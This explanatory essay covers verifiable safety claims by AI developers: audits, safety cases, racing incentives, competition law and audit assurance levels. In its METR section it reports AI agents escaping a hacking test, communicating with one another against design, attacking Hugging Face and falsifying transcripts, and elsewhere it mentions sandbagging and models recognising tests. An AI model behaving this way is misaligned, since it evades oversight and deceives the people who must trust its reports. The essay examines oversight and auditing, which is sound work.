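# Verifiable claims in AI development: audits, bounties, shared standards and competition law

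## Verifiable claims and why they involve rival firms

In AI development, a verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system or the company behind it that is precise enough for evidence to show it false. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, make many safety statements, such as that they tested a model for dangerous abilities, that thieves cannot easily copy it, or that they will hold it back if the tests go badly. Customers, governments and other developers have to decide how far to rely on these statements, usually without being able to look inside the company.

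In April 2020, 59 authors from 30 universities, companies and research institutes published a long report on how to make such statements checkable. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on the likelihood of their being true. Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to have as much confidence in a developer as the evidence supports, and they rarely expected certainty.

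The examples that Brundage and colleagues give of developers' claims range from checkable to uncheckable. If a company says it will follow the data protocols it has specified, an inspector can read the protocols and compare them with the logs. A promise to act broadly in line with society's interests is too vague to check. Much of what developers say is closer to the second example, and Brundage and colleagues thought this vagueness was perhaps the most serious obstacle to verification.

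Claims to follow ethics principles are especially hard to verify. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published such principles. A company that publishes principles accepts a standard by which others may judge it, but the principles aren't binding, and people can argue endlessly over whether a given act breaches them. The report notes that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

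Transparency means making information available, which is different from making claims that others can verify. A company can publish hundreds of pages without making a claim that a reader could test, or it can let an auditor check one narrow claim in confidence and publish only the result. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has a stated property, and it is certain as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Brundage and colleagues used "verify" more loosely, partly because in 2020 the proof techniques could not handle machine-learning models of realistic size, and most of the properties that people cared about had no mathematical definition.

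The remaining claims are promises, such as the several items on the 2020 list that begin with "we will". When a company makes a promise, outsiders can check only that it made it. Later, they can check whether the company kept or changed the promise, but that does not force the company to keep it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided a hard example in February 2026. Since September 2023 it had followed voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, built from if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Under the original wording, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reproduces, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if ability grew faster than the safety procedures.

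Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

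An outsider could easily have checked the change itself, because Anthropic publishes every version of the policy with a log of changes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the old pledge had always been weaker than its reputation. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

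It was harder to establish whether Anthropic had complied. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were small, but the public learned of them because the company chose to review itself and report the result.

The whole pledge depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that was even harder to determine. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the post announcing the new version that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but the science of testing could not settle whether they had crossed them. Williams and Freund report a related reason for the rewrite: the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would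 trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Under the new rules, a third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The chief executive and a designated officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a company trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see what the current policy is and when it changes. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every developer already has that freedom, whereas the old text had at least implied a duty to pause.

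Public promises still have some value. Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a well-known promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. But they had always doubted that the company would really pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not follow. Their judgement of Anthropic's candour seems right, but accepting it also means accepting that the pledge, however closely people watched it, was never going to bind the company as a contract or statute would.

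### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have a more exact method for claims about a system as it stands today. In the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, they often use a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which Brundage and colleagues drew on for AI. A claim is an assertion put forward for others to accept, such as "this reactor is safe to operate". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, design documents, operating history or formal analysis. The argument states explicitly why the evidence supports the claim, a step that people tend to leave out. A claim made without any support counts as an assumption, and whoever makes it has to label it as one.

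The finished document is called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In some industries, a regulator must find the case convincing before issuing a certificate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that a frontier developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

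The claim "this model is safe to release" is too vague to test. The first step is to make it concrete by naming the version, the users, the safeguards, the harm and the period. For example, it could become "Offering this version to the public through the company's own website, with its current filters, will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely over the next six months." The second step is to split this claim into parts. A real case would have many more branches than the illustrative split below.

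| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is releasing the same model that it tested | Version records; digital fingerprints of the model's files | Yes, with access to the files |
| Even without filters, the model gives a novice little real help towards a biological weapon | Knowledge tests; probing by experts; laboratory trials | In part: the results can stay ambiguous |
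| The filters stop people from getting dangerous help | Attacks by hired testers; flaws that outsiders report | Yes for known attacks. No for attacks that nobody has yet invented |
| Criminal groups cannot steal the model | Security audit; trial break-ins | In part: for thieves no more skilled than the testers |
| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Comparison of test and usage records; study of the model's internal workings | No, not with confidence: a model may recognise a test |
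| The company will withdraw the model if serious misuse appears | A written procedure; staff with the authority to act | No: this is a promise. Only the procedure is open to inspection |
| The benefits justify the risk that remains | Estimates of both | No: this is a value judgement |

Anthropic has reported its own difficulties with the biological row. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they end.

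The row about behaviour in tests affects several other rows in the table. When testers report that a model refused to help with a weapon, treating that as evidence for the claim assumes that the model will act the same way with real users. If the model can tell a test from real use and adjusts its behaviour, the results in those other rows become much weaker evidence, even where an outsider has checked them. The table as a whole also assumes that its list of dangers is complete, which no test establishes. The method cannot fix either weakness, but it lets a critic see which assumptions to challenge, which the bare sentence "this model is safe to release" does not.

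OpenAI has since moved the demand to an earlier point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for how well it does.) It said these documents should ideally be safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

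The journalist 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training") how OpenAI plans to test its own safety arguments. Someone from a different team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the arguments hold, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its models did. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

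That last statement is a fairly good claim about conduct, because an auditor could ask to see the case for each run, the dissent and the date of the review. Judging whether the arguments are sound is a separate and harder task, and here the people with the veto work for the company whose schedule is at stake.

The 2020 report identified ten mechanisms (processes, tools or institutions) that produce evidence, and sorted them into three groups.

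| Group | Mechanism | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | An independent check of a developer's claims |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises | Flaws that staff or hired testers find by acting as attackers |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Flaws that outsiders report for a reward |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | A record of what has gone wrong elsewhere |
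| Software | Audit trails | Logs of how people built and used a system |
| Software | Interpretability | Insight into why a model gives the output it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical backing for promises about personal data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Support for claims about privacy and security |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | An exact account of the computing power behind a project |
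| Hardware | Computing support for academia | Researchers outside industry who can test its claims |

A developer can adopt some of these alone, but others are of little use unless several firms take part. For example, if only one company contributes to a pool of incident reports, the pool contains nothing beyond that company's own files.

### Why one firm's care depends on another's

The 2020 report lists competing developers among the people who need verifiable claims. One of its opening questions is whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practice and not cut corners to get ahead. The reasoning behind that question comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI. They began from the premise that companies ordinarily make safe products because customers pay more for them, courts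 award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators set rules. They argued that each of these incentives is weaker than usual in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

Testing takes time and money. If firms are racing to release a product and being first is very valuable, each has a reason to test less when it expects the others to do the same. They can all end up in much the same position relative to one another, but with riskier products.

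Askell and colleagues model this as a two-player game with letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Firms A and B each choose to be careful or hasty. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, first example | A's payoff, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0 | 0 |
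| Hasty | Careful | 3 | 5 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 2 | 2 |

In the first example, A prefers to be careful if B is careful too. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B is careful. A's average payoff is then 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from rushing. A therefore does better by being careful when 4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds.

A therefore hurries if it thinks B is equally likely to take care or to hurry, since care is worth 2 and haste 2.5. Suppose an auditor whom A trusts now inspects B and finds its testing in good order, raising A's estimate that B will take care to 80 per cent. Care is then worth 3.2 and haste 2.8, so A slows down. If B gets equally good evidence about A, the checks raise each firm's payoff from 2 to 4 without any fine or signed agreement.

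The second example changes only the payoff to a lone hasty firm, which is now 5, perhaps because the first product to market captures most of the customers. Haste is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, so care would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does. Even if a flawless audit showed that B was being careful, A would still gain by hurrying. Both firms hurry and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had taken care.

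The outcome changes only if the payoffs change. A fine of 1.5 on haste, imposed by a regulator or by a contract between the firms, lowers its payoff to 3*p* + 0.5. Care is then the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. With a fine above 2, care is better whatever B does. Checking still matters because haste has to be detected before it can be fined. If inspectors catch it only half the time, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

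Repeated dealings between firms can partly substitute for a fine. A firm that hurries alone gains one extra point today, but it loses two points in every later round if its rival responds by hurrying from then on. Askell and colleagues note that this makes cooperation easier over time, provided each firm can see what the other did. They also note that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a single round, leaving firms with less to lose later.

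Askell and colleagues left open whether a real AI race would produce this trap at all, and how bad it would be. Coming second is sometimes an advantage, because a later firm can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less than either example assumes. Drug companies also profit from speed, without a general collapse in safety. The best explanation Askell and colleagues offer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made these companies bear the cost of failure. In the table's terms, the payoffs for drug companies changed long ago. Real firms also choose how careful to be, and may disagree in good faith over whether one of them has fallen short.

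Anthropic's revised policy reads like a response to the first example. Anthropic says it will match or exceed its competitors' level of protection, and delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. In many cases, Anthropic says, it will not have enough information to know whether this condition is met. The strength of one developer's commitment therefore depends on how well others' claims can be checked. A developer facing the payoffs in the second example would have reason to seek terms that bind its rivals as well as itself.

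### What competition law is for

Agreements between rivals attract competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law. It aims to keep firms competing where that benefits customers, and to stop agreements that leave customers worse off, such as price fixing. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, because every seller would earn more if all of them kept prices high, but none dares to do it alone. Buyers benefit from the lower prices, so the law stops sellers from agreeing to raise them. A race on safety can look the same to the firms involved, so an official can't infer from their wish to agree that an agreement would serve the public. A single agreement may also both help and harm the public. A pact to hold back new models until testing is complete could prevent a disaster, but it would also keep better products from customers and spare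 each firm the expense of keeping up. Askell and colleagues answer that firms can agree on a minimum of care and still compete in research, but somebody has to check that the agreement goes no further. Even exchanging evidence carries a risk, because a rival that learns a company's research or release plans while verifying its safety can use them to decide how hard it needs to compete.

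## Third-party audits

An outside auditor can examine a company's confidential evidence without showing it to the company's rivals. Auditors read the files, test the systems and publish a conclusion that others can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose first author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, sets out a detailed plan for bringing this practice to AI. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

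An audit is broader than a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, such as how often it can write code that breaks into a computer. The score doesn't show whether the company released the model that the evaluators tested, or whether anyone acted on a bad result. A red-team exercise can prove that a flaw exists, but if the attackers fail, it shows only that they did not find one in the time they had. An auditor may use both methods, and will also look at the records, decisions and staff behind the results. A certificate states that something met a standard on a given date, and can follow either an audit or a quick review of the company's own paperwork.

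### How an audit works

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives criminals little help with cyberattacks and that managers followed the company's release rules before launch. Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor sign a contract specifying which claims, risks and systems the audit will cover and what the auditor may see.

An audit with a narrow scope can produce a true but misleading finding. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that people treat a sound finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. The auditor might examine the well-guarded public product and never learn of an internal version with broader permissions. The company might loosen a filter after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm once software chains many of its actions together. Or the public service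 might be secure while the computers that store the model are not, letting a thief copy the model and run it without any filters.

The contract also sets how much access the auditor gets to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). Auditors may also want training records, source code, meeting minutes and a version of the model without its safeguards, which shows what harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

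To protect these secrets, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops it issues. They can also use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers, in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of any decision where it would give them a conflict of interest.

The auditors then run tests and interview staff. They should choose their own methods, because a company could pick tests it will pass. They can write down in advance what result would count against the claim. In this example, they would try to make the model produce attack code, repeat some of the company's own tests, and ask staff who approved the launch and on what evidence. The company has to promise not to train on the auditors' questions, since otherwise its next model will already have been trained on the test. Auditors must also watch for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms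 on a test.

The company then sees the draft findings and may correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed, and object to the conclusions. The auditors record its objections and how they dealt with them. Correction can easily turn into negotiation at this stage, so Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes the two sides can't settle. If the company has refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

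The full report goes to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public gets a summary of the scope, the level of confidence and the conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Finally, a report of this kind would name the version of the system, its filters and how the company offers it, and the findings would expire when any of these changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year of matters that change slowly, such as governance, an extra review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of how the live service behaves.

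### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a system that permanently deletes important files, or one that resists human control.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data.
- Harms that emerge from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

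Brundage and colleagues compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. The second exception depends on a judgement of what is significant, so the result is weaker than it first looks. They also leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

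Company policies only partly match the list. In a comparison of seven large developers, information security was the only category their policies fully covered. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, did not cover emergent social harms.

An audit's conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors directly check more of what they would otherwise take on trust.

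| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system; some internal documents | The company's written statements are accurate, and it is hiding nothing | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | A partial view of the models' workings; safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | The parts sampled are typical of the rest, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
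| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any system, process or decision | The monitoring tools work, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with unannounced inspections and physical checks of hardware | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 |

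At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could say that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-funded company or state is trying hard to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

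Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even these figures are small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing, so cost alone does not explain why so few audits happen.

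The two highest levels are not yet feasible, partly because an auditor would have to prove that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would need to account for how the company used its computing power, which is still technically hard to do reliably.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would convince a sceptic are often those a company or government most wants to protect. Arms inspectors have faced the same conflict, and countries developed special technology to deal with it. Secure hardware and cryptographic evidence could eventually help with this in AI, but trials of fully confidential testing had used only small models not in commercial service. The checks would also have to run continuously, because an important change can take effect almost at once. The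 dates in the table assume heavy investment will start soon, and they are closer to targets than forecasts.

### Audit practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Few saw a model before its release, and those who did rarely had more than a few weeks with it and sometimes had only days. Evaluators seldom, if ever, saw training data or a model's internals.

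Some companies allowed outside testers so few questions per minute that large tests took too long. Others updated a model halfway through an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their computers were busy. Reporting was also uneven. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them, so nobody could ask them what they had done.

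Most third-party auditing measured models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide specialised in this work. Evaluators rarely verified companies' claims, partly because the claims were still too vague.

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and behaviour of advanced AI, reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

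Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do such assessments, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. But their account of the gaps is credible because it includes shortcomings in their own organisations' work.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen was partly checking work it had helped design, and a harsh report would have put both fees at risk.

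Paying auditors the same fee whatever they find removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Companies may also try auditor shopping, choosing whichever auditor seems most lenient. Standard contract terms make this harder by giving every auditor the same minimum access and the same right to report. A public record of who audited whom, and on what terms, would let others notice if a company kept changing auditors.

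Cooling-off periods address the conflicts of interest that arise when people move between auditing a company and working for it. An auditor who hopes to join a company soon may not want to embarrass it, and someone who has just left may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period in both directions. They accept that strict rules could leave too few qualified auditors, since many experts have worked for frontier developers or own shares in them. As a compromise, they would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

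Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor would probably exceed that limit. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide fund could pay instead. Insurers have a direct interest in assessing risk accurately because they lose money when they get it wrong. Brundage and colleagues did not choose among these options, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would no longer let the audited company pay.

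The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system and left the rest under the existing one.

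Under the reform, plants could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. In repeat measurements, the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest error would not produce. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant.

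This is strong evidence that auditors can produce worthless reports when the audited firm hires and pays them, even when they are measuring something simple. It also shows that better incentives for auditors can change how the audited firms behave. But the reform changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed. The plants also had a regulator who could punish them for high readings.

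A technician can measure smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and often there is no agreed limit. Randomly assigning auditors to developers is also harder when there are only a handful of developers and a small pool of qualified auditors. Repeat checks should transfer best to AI, since a separate team could re-run part of an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a way for an oversight body to inspect auditors.

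### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs.) OpenAI and outside researchers published separate accounts on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers one incident rather than a whole company, but it shows what outsiders can learn when a frontier developer gives them access.

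Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

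The investigators had unusually deep access by the standards of 2025. They read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For most of the work on the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR's investigators pointed out what might be missing, and OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some they already had. METR expanded and revised its report after each return visit. If the work had stopped after two days, the public would have received a less accurate account, even though the investigators were just as careful.

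To test whether the new data were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. From these data, they established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were more cautious about motive, but the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored rather than to steal the answers.

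Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement was worse than human researchers'. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation. METR discloses all of this. A later investigation would be stronger if a different developer's model did part of the reading.

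The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. They had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems either, and had to ask for each set of data. The agreement excluded several matters that an auditor of the company would want to examine, such as:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked;
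- whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound, and whether its planned repairs would work;
- similar behaviour before the period under study, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

METR therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem, and did not claim to. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it did not vouch for it.

OpenAI also kept some control over what METR could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR said at the start of its public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases that METR pointed out. This makes the redactions much less worrying, because readers can rely on METR's word instead of OpenAI's.

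METR refused payment but was still not fully independent. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry while tightly restricting it. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as US air-crash investigators, required by law if companies refused.

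METR has also asked for more access. The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from test environments or faked results.

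The visit had some features of assurance level AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to raw reasoning, but it was far shorter than an audit at that level and covered only one event. It gives good reason to believe METR's account of what the agents did in those days, but hardly any basis for judging how OpenAI manages risk in general.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator would have continuing access like an employee's, whereas METR had to leave after each visit and ask to come back. Brundage and colleagues mention embedding evaluators as a simple way to keep an audit up to date without waiting for new monitoring technology. US regulators already use this arrangement for the most important banks and for nuclear power plants.

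In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's visits do not fulfil either commitment, because they came before both and were for a single investigation.

AI companies' promises will be more credible when outsiders can check their terms. A company could give an evaluator a desk and a staff pass but still keep them out of the meetings where managers decide on a launch. The important terms include who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, what they may examine without asking, and what they may publish if they disagree with a decision. An inspector at a bank or a nuclear plant can rely on a regulator's legal powers. A private evaluator is there at the company's invitation, and after months in the same office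 may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating the evaluators would help keep them independent of the staff's views, and a right to publish their dissent would help offset their lack of legal powers.

### Duties to commission an audit

A company that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that existing regulations generally required developers to have a safety policy but contained few substantive standards for an auditor to apply. A developer could therefore pass an audit by complying with its own weak policy.

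The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it must obtain independent evaluations, including after a model is on the market, unless they cannot find qualified assessors. While qualified assessors are scarce, developers could use this exception to avoid evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

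California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury and damage. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. If legislators adopt SB 813's approach, they will therefore also need something like AB 1405, with real powers to remove bad auditors.

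The federal government has preferred softer measures. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that hired a friendly auditor for a narrow review could claim to have complied.

The Justice Department has a more indirect influence. On 3 December 2026 it announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (Eslinger, *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*, 2026). The announcement emphasised independent testing, ongoing monitoring and limits on what automated systems may do (STL.News, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*, 2026). The guidance came from the department's Super Intelligence Task Force,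 named after the government's new official term for AI. The group's tasks include guidance on compliance (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

The guidance created no new crime and no general duty to hire an auditor. But prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and on what terms to settle. A company that can produce the results of serious independent tests done before an incident may therefore get better treatment. This gives companies a reason to commission tests and to keep the results, even embarrassing ones.

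Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after Enron to oversee the auditors of company accounts. It would set government-approved standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Purchasing rules are easier to introduce, but they would not cover developers that sell nothing to the state.

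### What one firm can do alone

A developer can hire an auditor, open its records and publish the findings without its rivals' consent. It can also let an evaluator work inside the company, promise not to punish testers who criticize it, and let the auditor state which passages the company removed from the report. Anthropic adopted its yearly outside review, and OpenAI invited METR in, without waiting for an industry agreement. A company could have supplied most of what was missing in December 2025, such as longer access and fuller reporting, on its own.

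Comparing companies is harder, because two clean reports are little evidence of which developer is safer if one auditor used a strict test for cyberattacks and the other an easy one. Common criteria solve this, but they are hard to write independently because the people who know most about frontier models mainly work for the firms the criteria will govern. Evaluators can do part of the work. Eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has produced a first standard on matters such as access, independence and disclosure. Accreditation for auditors also needs wide acceptance, because a qualification that only one developer recognises does little for an auditor's reputation.

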